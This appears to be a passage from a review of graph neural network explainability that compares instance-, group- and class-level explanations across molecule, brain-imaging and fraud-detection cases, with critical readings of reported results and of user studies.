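GCSGNN's lead over GCFExplainer should be treated with more caution. GCFExplainer looks only for counterfactuals close to the inputs, whereas GCSGNN's coverage has no distance limit. GCSGNN's changes on the three molecule datasets are 1.6 to 2.6 times as large. The post-hoc methods also had to explain GCSGNN's own model, which was trained to make GCSGNN's edits work. The coverage figures for MUTAG all correspond to counts out of 124 molecules, about two-thirds of the dataset, so the evaluation probably included molecules from the training set. Results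 also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.65 points on AIDS and 18.40 on CIFAR10.

Zheng and colleagues tried two, three, four and five edits on BZR_MD. Two worked best, and larger numbers produced redundant edits and lower coverage. In the maximum coverage problem, adding an explanation to an existing set can't reduce the total. Coverage can fall in GCSGNN because it trains a new model for each number of edits, $k$, instead of keeping the first two edits and adding a third. Its loss also favours edits that each work on every graph over edits that specialise. Zheng and colleagues did not report a test with a single edit, so two may already be more than this model needs.

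### Coverage at what distance

Without a distance limit, one explanation is always enough. Any harmless molecule can serve as the counterfactual for every mutagen, because enough edits turn any graph into any other. With a limit of one or two edits, almost every input may need its own counterfactual. Fournier and Medya describe the same trade-off in choosing $\theta$, where a small value gives explanations specific to an input and a larger one gives better summaries. A claim that ten graphs cover 37% of a class therefore means little without the distance limit used.

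A small average edit can also be misleading. In the GCSGNN experiments, RCExplainer had the smallest average change on AIDS, 4.69, but it found counterfactuals for only 0.04% of the inputs. Averaging over only the successful cases makes a method look better when it fails on the hard ones. For this reason, *MPGE* (2026), which presents an explainer for molecules, reports coverage before quality. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the median distance over all inputs, covered or not. For ten graphs, this median ranges from 0.11 on Mutagenicity to 0.19 on Proteins.

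Coverage can also depend on details that have little to do with the explanation. When *MPGE* applied a common procedure for turning an explainer's scores into edits on a subset of BBBP, the coverage of an older method, CF², rose from 2.8% to 63.9%. The new method reached 65.3%, so nearly all of its apparent advantage came from that procedure.

### When to stop adding explanations

One explanation is enough if it covers nearly the whole class with few wrong cases. One that covers little of the class can also be enough if the reader only wants to find a fault, as with the false House-X that GNNInterpreter generated.

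For most other purposes a class needs several explanations, limited by how many the reader is willing to study. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) observes that a larger set of counterfactual graphs is harder to understand, and Huang and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of graphs alone. That measure is crude, because ten molecules of 30 atoms take longer to read than ten small motifs, and a chemist has to compare each counterfactual with an input to see what changed.

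The number of additional inputs that each new explanation covers is a more useful guide. Of the rules that Cavalcante and Rocha extracted for Cora, the broadest applies to 374 of the 2,708 papers, and the top ten together apply to 2,162. The other 67 rules cover the remaining 546, about eight papers each. A reader of those 67 rules learns about a few papers at a time, much as with instance-level explanations, and Cavalcante and Rocha accept that nobody will realistically read the whole list.

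A sensible way to choose the number of explanations is to select them on half of the inputs, measure how many more inputs each one explains in the other half, and stop when the next would add only a handful. Instance-level explanations can cover the remaining inputs. The 100 mutagens in the example would then need two rules and ten separate explanations, which is no longer than a list of twelve rules and doesn't present ten isolated cases as general patterns.

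## Which level gives people more insight

The third point of disagreement is which level helps people most. The answer may depend on whether they want to predict the model's output for a new input, find the model's faults, or form a scientific hypothesis about the data. Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *GCExplainer*, claim that class-level concepts give better insight into a GNN than GNNExplainer's instance-level explanations. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) counters that instance-level explainers can be more accurate, especially for individual inputs.

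Finding out which level gives people more insight requires experiments with people, which are rare in this field. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) describes DrugExplorer, a tool for finding new uses for existing drugs, as one of very few works on GNN explanations to take a human-centred approach.

### Text or a drawing

*GnnXemplar*, whose method writes rules for representative nodes, reports the largest survey. Its 60 participants had a background in computer science or engineering, and some do research on graphs. Each person answered five questions. Each question showed a class explanation as a written rule and as a drawn subgraph, and asked which better conveyed the GNN's reasoning. Participants chose the written rule in 200 of 300 answers, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the drawing.

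A drawing can't show a list of 128 numbers for each node, so the researchers left node features out of the text as well. This made the comparison fairer, but it also kept participants from seeing the keywords that make the usual rules for Cora easy to read.

In one question, the researchers used a small, simple drawing to check that people weren't choosing text out of habit. People chose the text by 36 to 24, a lead that was not statistically significant, and the researchers took this as a sign that participants were judging each case. But people also chose the text by 38 to 22 in another question, so the simple drawing may have made little difference.

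Nobody in the survey saw an instance-level explanation, so the results provide no evidence about which level is better. They also don't measure understanding, because participants were told that there were no right or wrong answers and never had to predict how the GNN would classify a node.

### A rule that revealed a fault

A case study in the same paper is better evidence for class-level explanations. In the Questions dataset, an edge joins two users of a question-and-answer site if one has answered the other's question. Both active and inactive users connect mainly to active ones. Yet the rule for the inactive class requires at least half of a user's immediate neighbours to be inactive.

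The rules matched the GNN's predictions closely on this dataset, so a bad explanation probably wasn't the only cause of the mismatch. The researchers drew the surroundings of some inactive users twice, once with the true labels and once with the GNN's predictions. The GNN had classified the neighbours as inactive too, including some who were active. *GnnXemplar* concludes that the GNN had wrongly learned that inactive users cluster together, probably because most users in the data are active and do cluster. The GNN's overall accuracy was 97%, but about a third of the users it classified as inactive were active.

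An explanation should match the model even where the model is wrong. A rule that inactive users have mostly active neighbours would have been true of the site but not of the GNN, and it would have given an engineer no reason to suspect a fault. But someone studying the site would form a false hypothesis if they took the rule that matches the GNN as a finding about users, so they need to compare it with the true labels before drawing any conclusion about people.

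The study is less convincing about what caused the errors. The rule relies on the neighbours' predicted labels, which are not among the GNN's inputs. Message passing tends to give adjacent nodes similar vectors, so neighbours may get the same label whatever the GNN has learned about activity. A direct test would be to change an active user's connections and run the GNN again. The diagnosis also used both levels, since the researchers suspected the cause from the class rule and then checked it by examining individual users.

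### GRAFT: the features that matter for each class

Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, designed a class-level method specifically for finding faults. It lists the input features that matter most for each class and ignores the shape of the graph:

1. Choose ten nodes from the class. Start with the one whose vector is closest to the class average, then repeatedly add the node farthest from those already chosen.
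2. Use Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, to get each feature's contribution to the class score for each node.
3. Average the sizes of these contributions over the ten nodes, ignoring their signs, and rank the features.
4. Give the top 15 features to a large language model, which writes a short description of the class and revises it once.

If the word "reward" contributes 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1 in three papers, its average importance is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5. Because step 3 ignores signs, a word that counts strongly against a class can rank as high as one that counts for it. A word that is absent from a paper contributes zero, so the list can't show whether the GNN classifies papers by the words they lack.

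For the auditing experiment, Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the other nodes. They then trained a new GNN and checked where the feature ranked in GRAFT's list for that class. It was in the top three for all 11 combinations of dataset and GNN design, and first for nine of them.

However, counting which features are common in the class would also have found it, as Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge. A harder test would include a feature that is common in the class but that the GNN cannot use, for instance because its weights are fixed at zero. Integrated Gradients would give this feature no importance, whereas a frequency count would still rank it near the top.

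### What GRAFT's fidelity measures

The main evaluation covered 13 datasets and four GNN designs (GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN), with five training runs for each combination. Sahoo and Mishra define its "Fid−" as the fraction of the GNN's accuracy that remains when the GNN gets only the top 20 features, so higher is better. This definition differs from the fidelity minus used elsewhere.

They report values of 0.64 to 0.90 on citation and co-authorship networks, although their full results for these networks go as low as 0.44. On Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages, the values range from 0.20 to 0.35. For these two networks, they conclude that GNNs rely mainly on graph structure.

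The low scores may also reflect weak models. GraphSAGE classified only 31.5% of Squirrel's nodes correctly with all the features. The reported values look more like accuracies averaged over the classes than fractions of the original accuracy. GIN scored exactly 0.200 on Squirrel in every run, which is what a model would get by putting every node in one of the five classes. If the values are averaged accuracies, GraphSAGE's score of 0.258 on Squirrel is not far below what it achieves with all the features.

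Sahoo and Mishra also compared GRAFT's features with the most common features in each class and with random ones, using one GNN per dataset:

| Dataset | GRAFT | Most common | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.153 |
| PubMed | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.344 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.068 |
| Computers | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.124 |
| Squirrel | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.202 |

Counting common features doesn't use the GNN, yet it scores almost as well on Cora and better on Coauthor-CS. A high score therefore doesn't by itself show that a list describes the model rather than just the data.

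The lists also change when the GNN is retrained. The average overlap between the top-20 lists from different runs was below 0.4 on 11 of the 13 datasets. On CiteSeer it was 0.19, so two lists typically shared about six features. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the trained models. The perfect overlap for GIN on Squirrel is one of the highlighted successes, but this combination also scored exactly 0.200, so a stable list can still be uninformative.

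People rated 34 of the written descriptions highly, with average accuracy scores between 4.38 and 4.79 out of 5 across five datasets. But they saw the class name and the top five features beside each description, so a description of reinforcement learning that mentions rewards and policies would look accurate whatever the GNN was doing. Sahoo and Mishra list the lack of a control with shuffled features as a limitation.

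GRAFT doesn't show which level is better for finding faults, because each of its lists averages ten instance-level explanations. Someone who read those ten separately might well have noticed the artificial feature too.

### Studies of people who saw explanations

No study of GNNs appears to have compared what people learn from instance-level and class-level explanations. The existing studies mostly stay within one level:

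- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, analysed ratings from ten people on ten instance-level explanations of Cora papers. People accepted an explanation more readily if the GNN's output for the subgraph was close to its output for the full graph. The participants could see both outputs, so they didn't have to predict anything.
- *GraphXAIN* (2024) asked machine learning researchers and practitioners to rate explanations of single predictions, with and without a written narrative, on qualities such as how convincing they were.
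- In *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), the researchers themselves judged explanations from their own instance-level method and from GNNExplainer, without knowing which was which.

Studies of other kinds of model do compare levels. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures as a zebra. One group got no explanation. A second saw how much concepts such as stripes mattered for the zebra class in general, and a third also saw how much those concepts mattered for each picture.

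| Explanation | Accuracy in predicting the classifier | Accuracy where the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Class-level | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Class-level and instance-level | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Class-level explanations alone didn't help, but we can't conclude that they did harm, because the published scores for the group without explanations are inconsistent. Its overall score is 0.69, yet it scored no more than 0.68 on any of the three types of picture. Schrouff and colleagues also warn that the task favours instance-level explanations, since each question is about a single picture and many cases are borderline.

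The instance-level scores may also have given away the answer. They measure how much each concept contributed to the classifier's output for a given picture. If all the concepts score near zero, the classifier probably didn't choose "zebra". In one published example, a picture of a cross between a zebra and a donkey, every score was zero and the prediction was "not zebra". Participants could have used this clue without learning how the classifier worked. The gain was smaller and not statistically significant on the pictures the classifier got wrong.

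*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of a model that predicts heart disease on 50 people without expertise in medicine or AI, 49 of whom were included in the analysis. An instance-level explanation gave the rule that applied to one patient, while a class-level one listed every rule for high risk and identified the patient's own. Participants rated the two about equally easy to understand, but they made more errors with the class-level explanations when picking out the features the model used. Their error rates for the easy and hard explanations were 0.07 and 0.13 at the instance level, and 0.19 and 0.30 at the class level.

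The class-level task was harder because participants had to identify every feature in the model, not only those on one patient's path. Even so, the result suggests that preference surveys like the one in *GnnXemplar* may be a poor guide to how well people understand explanations. In a cluster analysis, the two groups that favoured class-level explanations contained 38 of the 49 participants, but both made more mistakes with them.

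The evidence on recommender systems is also mixed. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021), nine of 30 participants mentioned forgetting or rarely using the instance-level explanations, while one mentioned not using the class-level explanation. But one of the study's measures showed no difference between the levels, and participants suggested that the two might serve different purposes.

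### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would use a GNN that has at least one planted fault and whose behaviour is already known from experiments on its inputs. Researchers would randomly assign people to instance-level, group-level or class-level explanations, or to none. All the explanations should be in the same form, such as text, and every participant should have the same reading time. For the group level, the researchers would have to decide whether participants choose the groups themselves, as in GNNAnatomy.

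Participants would then predict the GNN's output for new inputs without seeing explanations of them, so the explanations couldn't give away the answers. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes earlier protocols in which people make predictions first without explanations and then with them. The first stage would show what participants could already guess. An answer should count as correct if it matches the GNN's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) scores people's predictions of an image classifier this way.

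In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), participants predicted a model's output on movie reviews. The model was right 93.5% of the time, so people could have done well just by judging the reviews themselves. The researchers therefore chose reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. Participants who had studied random explanations scored 75%, compared with 68% and 69% for those who had studied explanations from two real methods, although the differences were not statistically significant. An experiment on GNNs should also include a group with random explanations.

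Asking participants to predict the model's output on new inputs may still favour class-level explanations, because instance-level ones describe inputs that the participants have already seen. To balance this, the researchers could also show participants a molecule with its prediction and ask which change to the molecule would reverse the prediction. To test how well participants find faults, they could record how many identify the planted fault and how many report faults that don't exist. To test scientific hypotheses, they could ask participants to write a rule for the true labels, then check the rule on new data. Molecules with artificial labels, like those of Proszewska and colleagues, would suit this last test because the correct rule is known.

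The experiment would need only about 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, if scores varied as much as they did among Schrouff and colleagues' participants. Replacing the people with language models would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that explanations often changed the models' predictions only slightly, apparently because the models relied on prior knowledge of the task.

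## How practitioners choose a level

No one has tested which level of GNN explanation people learn most from, so applied researchers choose a level without that evidence. They often explain single inputs first and then combine the results, because they want to learn about a set of molecules or patients. They differ mainly in how they combine the explanations and what they check them against.

### From single compounds to a class of antibiotics

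Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues used this approach to find a new class of antibiotics (*Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, 2023). Wong and Collins summarise the paper in Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023).

Researchers looking for antibiotics first tested whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing, and whether it killed three types of human cell. They trained GNNs on the results and used these models to predict the effects of about 12 million other compounds. They then kept the compounds with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, a novel structure and properties suitable for a drug.

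The next step was to explain individual predictions. For each compound, a search repeatedly removed atoms and bonds and scored what remained, to find a substructure that accounted for much of the prediction. Wong and Collins call this substructure the compound's rationale. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a later review, identifies the search as Monte Carlo tree search, which SubgraphX also uses.

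| Step | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Tested in the laboratory to train the GNNs | 39,312 |
| Scored by the trained GNNs | 12,076,365 |
| Left after filtering | 3,646 |
| Given a rationale | 380 |
| Shared the rationale chosen for detailed study | 2 |
| Reduced infection in mice | 1 |

The filters kept about one compound in 3,300. The researchers tested the subset with rationales in the laboratory, then concentrated on one rationale that two compounds shared. Both compounds worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and one of them also lowered MRSA levels in two mouse models.

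The shared rationale is a group-level explanation by the definitions used here, since it describes only some of the compounds that the GNN predicts to be active. It would summarize the model very poorly, but the researchers wanted one new class of drug and didn't need to account for every prediction.

The laboratory tests also did not measure fidelity, because the two compounds would have killed bacteria even if the rationale had misrepresented the GNN. The result is good evidence that instance-level explanations can lead to a useful hypothesis, but weaker evidence about what the GNN relied on. Wong and Collins report that their approach substantially raised the rate of true discoveries, but the GNN's predictions and the filters could also have contributed to the increase.

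*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* considers the study a significant advance over the discovery of halicin, an antibiotic that researchers had found earlier with an unexplained model. It says that halicin's discovery lacked a mechanistic explanation and points to the compound's low similarity to known antibiotics, which shows only that halicin was new. A rationale doesn't explain how a compound works either. Wong and Collins describe their models as "mechanism agnostic", and they learned from detailed studies of the two compounds that both disrupt the pH gradient across the bacterial membrane.

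### Patients and groups in brain imaging

Explanations of brain scans are easier to combine than explanations of molecules because the graphs of different patients usually have the same brain regions as nodes. Researchers can therefore average a region's importance over many patients without aligning the graphs.

Most studies report results for both individual patients and groups. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, the survey of dementia research, lists 31 studies of Alzheimer's disease. It classifies 29 as giving both local and global explanations and two as giving only global ones. "Global" here means a summary over the whole dataset. Of the eight studies of Parkinson's disease, four give only global explanations. No study in either list gives only local ones.

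The survey found only one Alzheimer's study that had formally evaluated whether its explanations were correct. That study used expert judgement as the standard, and its explanations scored 71%. Experts can confirm that a region is plausible, but this doesn't show whether the GNN used it.

Ling, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable graph neural network based on metabolic brain imaging for differential diagnosis*, studied 1,275 patients with Parkinson's disease or one of two conditions that resemble it, and 220 healthy people. A reliable way to tell the conditions apart would be valuable because about 20% to 30% of patients first diagnosed with Parkinson's turn out on pathological examination to have one of the other two. Each patient's graph has 96 brain regions. Their method scores a region by how much small changes to its features would affect the predicted probability, and a connection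 by its average attention weight. It keeps the top 15% of connections, or 684 of the 4,560 possible pairs.

Ling and colleagues call this an enhanced GNNExplainer, although neither formula involves learning a mask. They report the findings by disease, such as low metabolism in the putamen for Parkinson's. The region scores alone can't show that metabolism is low, because they measure only the size of an effect and not its direction. Someone has to check the scans for that.

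An epilepsy surgeon has to decide which tissue to remove from one particular patient. In *Directed graph neural networks with partial directed coherence for seizure prediction*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a GNN to recognise an approaching seizure from scalp recordings. All 68 patients in their own cohort had been free of seizures for at least a year after surgery, so the site of the operation is a good indication of where each patient's seizures had started. The researchers compared GNNExplainer's subgraphs with the electrodes over that site. They analysed the patients in five clinical subtypes of 13 or 14 people each.

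Zhao and colleagues had already found stronger incoming connections at those electrodes in the data, and the subgraphs preserved this pattern. Some of this agreement follows from their method, which multiplies GNNExplainer's mask by the original strength of each connection. A connection with a mask of 0.5 and a strength of 0.8 therefore scores 0.40, ahead of one with a mask of 0.9 and a strength of 0.3, which scores 0.27.

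Zhao and colleagues' separate test on the GNN is more useful. They first deleted the top-ranked connections, then kept only those, to compare GNNExplainer with two gradient methods and a random ranking. But the GNN's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 82.8% when it had to classify patients who were not in its training data, so an explanation for a new patient would come from this weaker model. They also caution that their results are evidence at the level of electrodes and don't locate the source of the seizures in the brain.

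Other studies summarise by diagnosis. *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer’s Stage Assessment* scores the connections in each person's graph and combines the highest-scoring ones into a subgraph for each diagnostic group. To avoid relying on attention weights alone, it also removes the top 10% of connections and measures the effect on the model. *Universum Inspired Graph Contrast Learning for Major Depressive Disorder Identification* uses a gradient method to check whether the GNN relies mainly on plausible brain regions. The study chooses this method over GNNExplainer because it needs little compute, gives the same answer every time and scales to many people. It then uses a statistical test to compare the connections of patients and healthy people. This test finds differences in the scans, which would exist even if the GNN ignored those connections.

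The same caution applies to ready-made tools. *BrainNet Studio* (2026), a toolkit for brain networks, turns the signals from several kinds of trained model into group-level rankings of regions and connections. It presents them as candidates for further study, which seems right given how it calculates some of them. For one model, it scores a connection by multiplying the scores of the two regions it joins, so regions with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would get a connection score of 0.72 whether or not the model used that connection. For another, the ranking comes from the measured connectivity, so it may reflect little of what the model learned.

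An explanation can also pass a test of faithfulness to the model and still be of little clinical use. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a sleep-stage classifier whose predictions are explained with prototypes. The prototypes scored well on measures of how much the predictions depended on them, but they only partly matched known biomarkers and often included irrelevant material.

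### Scores pooled by class in network science

Some researchers avoid class-level methods because they doubt their reliability. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) used GNNExplainer instead, writing that class-level methods seem the best suited to studying how a GNN works but are "currently unreliable". They give no test results to support this, although the impossible molecules generated by XGNN and GNNInterpreter would offer some support.

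Their first task was to distinguish two kinds of random graph, each with 300 nodes and about 900 edges. Erdős–Rényi graphs place the edges at random. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and new nodes prefer to connect to nodes that already have many edges, which produces a few large hubs. Each node had four features:

- its degree, which is its number of edges
- the average degree of its neighbours
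- its clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves connected
- its core number, which is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ edges.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained three GNN designs with one to four layers, and all of them classified every graph correctly. They averaged GNNExplainer's feature scores over the nodes of each graph and compared the two classes. Neighbour degree and core number often scored as high as degree or higher, although the researchers had expected degree to matter most because the classes differ mainly in degree distribution. The scores also changed with the number of layers, the size of the vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient's score stayed steady, and it was low throughout.

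The results varied even more on a harder task, which used randomised copies of four real networks, including the internet and the US airport network. For each network, the GNNs again made no mistakes in distinguishing three types of copy, which preserved progressively more of the network's structure.

The mismatch with theory is less of a problem than it looks. Both kinds of random graph have an average degree of about 6, so average degree can't separate them. Neighbour degree can, because many nodes in a Barabási–Albert graph are connected to a hub. Core number also can, because each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph arrives with three edges, which gives almost every node a core number of exactly 3, whereas core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph. A GNN could therefore classify the graphs perfectly using either feature, and an explanation that highlighted the feature it used would be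 faithful.

The effect of the random seed is more worrying. As Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov point out, a new seed might change the solution the GNN learns or the explanation GNNExplainer produces, and their experiment can't separate the two. Di Mauro and colleagues found weakly correlated rankings even when they reran GNNExplainer on the same trained GNN, so the explainer probably causes at least some of the variation.

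The study also shows that the class level is hard to avoid. A feature's average importance over all the graphs of one class is a class-level explanation, even if an instance-level method produced the scores. The average can't be more trustworthy than those scores. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that such scores may describe one trained model to some extent, but can't support general conclusions about what distinguishes the networks. Researchers who want general conclusions could train the GNN with several seeds and report only the features that rank highly every time.

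### What the software offers and what it costs

The choice of level also depends on which methods are easy to run. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, a tutorial in PyTorch Geometric's documentation, covers GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and an interface to Captum, a library of attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients. All its examples explain single predictions, and it mentions no class-level method. A user who wants class rules or prototypes may have to rely on the code researchers release with their papers, which can contain errors like the one Geng and colleagues found in GraphTrail.

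Users can easily misread the PyG setting `explanation_type="model"`, which explains a prediction that the model made and does not produce a model-level explanation. The alternative, `"phenomenon"`, is for explaining what underlies the data. PGExplainer scores only edges, so PyG returns an error if the user asks PGExplainer for node importance.

With the tutorial's settings, GNNExplainer runs 200 rounds of optimisation for every explanation, while PGExplainer trains for 30 rounds over a dataset and then needs about one pass per explanation. Training PGExplainer on 1,000 graphs takes 30,000 passes, roughly the same as 150 runs of GNNExplainer. For a dataset of that size, PGExplainer therefore takes less computation overall if a practitioner needs more than about 150 explanations.

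Reported running times for explanation methods vary enormously. Researchers measured them on different computers and GNNs, so only the large differences are informative.

| Method | Output | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | Explanation of one molecule, after training | 0.03 seconds |
| GNNExplainer | Explanation of one molecule | 2 seconds |
| GNNInterpreter | Prototypes for one class of MUTAG | 12 seconds |
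| XGNN | Prototypes for one class of MUTAG | 128 seconds |
| LogicXGNN | Rules for 203,088 Reddit discussions | Just over an hour |
| GVEX | Subgraphs and patterns for 100,000 molecules | About 8 hours |
| INSIDE-GNN | Rules for 4,337 molecules | Almost 12 hours |

GNNExplainer would need about 80 minutes to explain the 2,401 mutagens in the Mutagenicity collection and 23 days to explain a million bank accounts, at two seconds per explanation. Running it five times to check for stability would take five times as long. A prototype takes much less time, apart from the time needed to check its coverage.

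### Matching the level to the question

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks* advises researchers to choose an explanation method according to their objective, such as finding biomarkers or supporting a personal diagnosis. The table applies this advice to the instance, group and class levels.

| Question | Level | Check to run | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model make this decision? | Instance | Remove the explanation, then keep only the explanation, and compare both results with random parts of the same size. Repeat with new random starts. | The explanation changes between runs, or the altered graph is unlike any real input. |
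| What would reverse this decision? | Instance | Run the GNN on the changed input, and ask an expert whether the change is possible. | The change flips the prediction but could never happen. |
| Does the model rely on something it shouldn't? | Class, then group | Test the rule on new inputs, then alter the suspect feature and run the GNN again. | The fault affects a minority that the class rule doesn't cover. |
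| Does the class contain several kinds of case? | Group | Test each description on new inputs, and remove each pattern from all the groups. | The groups reflect the settings or the size of the graphs, not different reasons. |
| What might be true of the world? | Group or class, often built from instances | Run a new experiment, or compare the pattern with true labels in new data. | The pattern is true of the model but not of the world. |

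The choice also depends on the data. When the task is to classify graphs with a few types of node, such as molecules, rules can be based on recurring motifs. In a large network with detailed features, rules about a node's features and neighbours are more practical. If every graph has the same nodes, as in brain imaging, a simple average over patients is a reasonable start, provided researchers also check how much the patients differ.

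Practitioners may not know in advance how varied a class is, but if the best single explanation covers few of its instances, that suggests there are others to find.

Practitioners also have reason to prefer an explanation that someone can test. Wong and colleagues could use a loose group of compounds because they could test them in a laboratory. A bank can't rerun a customer's history, but it can change the transfers in its data and see what the GNN predicts. A hospital that can neither run experiments nor change the input data has little basis for trusting an explanation at any level, even if the highlighted brain regions look plausible.

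### Auditing a fraud model

Bahi lists explainability as one of the constraints that determine whether organisations adopt GNNs. For fraud detection, a bank might need all three levels of explanation. In a hypothetical example, a GNN flags 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 accounts as fraudulent. Auditors write their explanations using last month's accounts and test them on this month's.

The auditors start at the class level, where the best rule for flagged accounts is that the account is less than 30 days old and has received money from at least ten others. The rule applies to 700 accounts, and the GNN flags 560 of them, so its precision is 0.80. Those 560 are 56% of all the accounts the GNN flags, so its coverage is 0.56. Its rule fidelity is 99.4%, but a rule that never flagged any account would score 99.0%. Investigators consider the rule sensible, and the model would pass if the audit stopped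 here.

The rule leaves 440 flagged accounts unexplained. The auditors cluster these by their vectors in the GNN and look at what the accounts in each cluster have in common:

| Group | Accounts | Confirmed as fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on nearly all their money within a day | 240 | 190 |
| Receive small, regular payments from abroad | 150 | 30 |
| No clear pattern | 50 | 20 |

The second group suggests a fault. Four in five of its members are innocent, and many may be receiving money from relatives. To test whether the GNN is reacting to the foreign payments, the auditors change the payments' country of origin to the bank's own, leave everything else the same and run the GNN again. It no longer flags 105 of the 150 accounts. The same change removes only six flags in the first group, so the payments' origin seems to matter mainly in the second. The bank now has a specific problem to fix,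 which the class rule didn't show because it affects too few accounts.

Then a customer from the second group disputes the decision to freeze an account. The group's explanation could be wrong for this account, because 45 of the 150 accounts kept their flags after the change. The auditors therefore run GNNExplainer on the account five times. Three payments from abroad appear in all five explanations. Deleting them from the graph lowers the predicted probability of fraud from 0.91 to 0.35, while deleting three random transfers lowers it to 0.89 on average.

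The bank can tell the customer which payments led to the flag. It still doesn't know whether they were fraudulent, so an employee has to look into them before deciding whether to unfreeze the account. Disputes from the 50 accounts without a clear pattern should be handled the same way. If the explanations for several of those accounts share a feature, the auditors can test it as a new group on next month's accounts.
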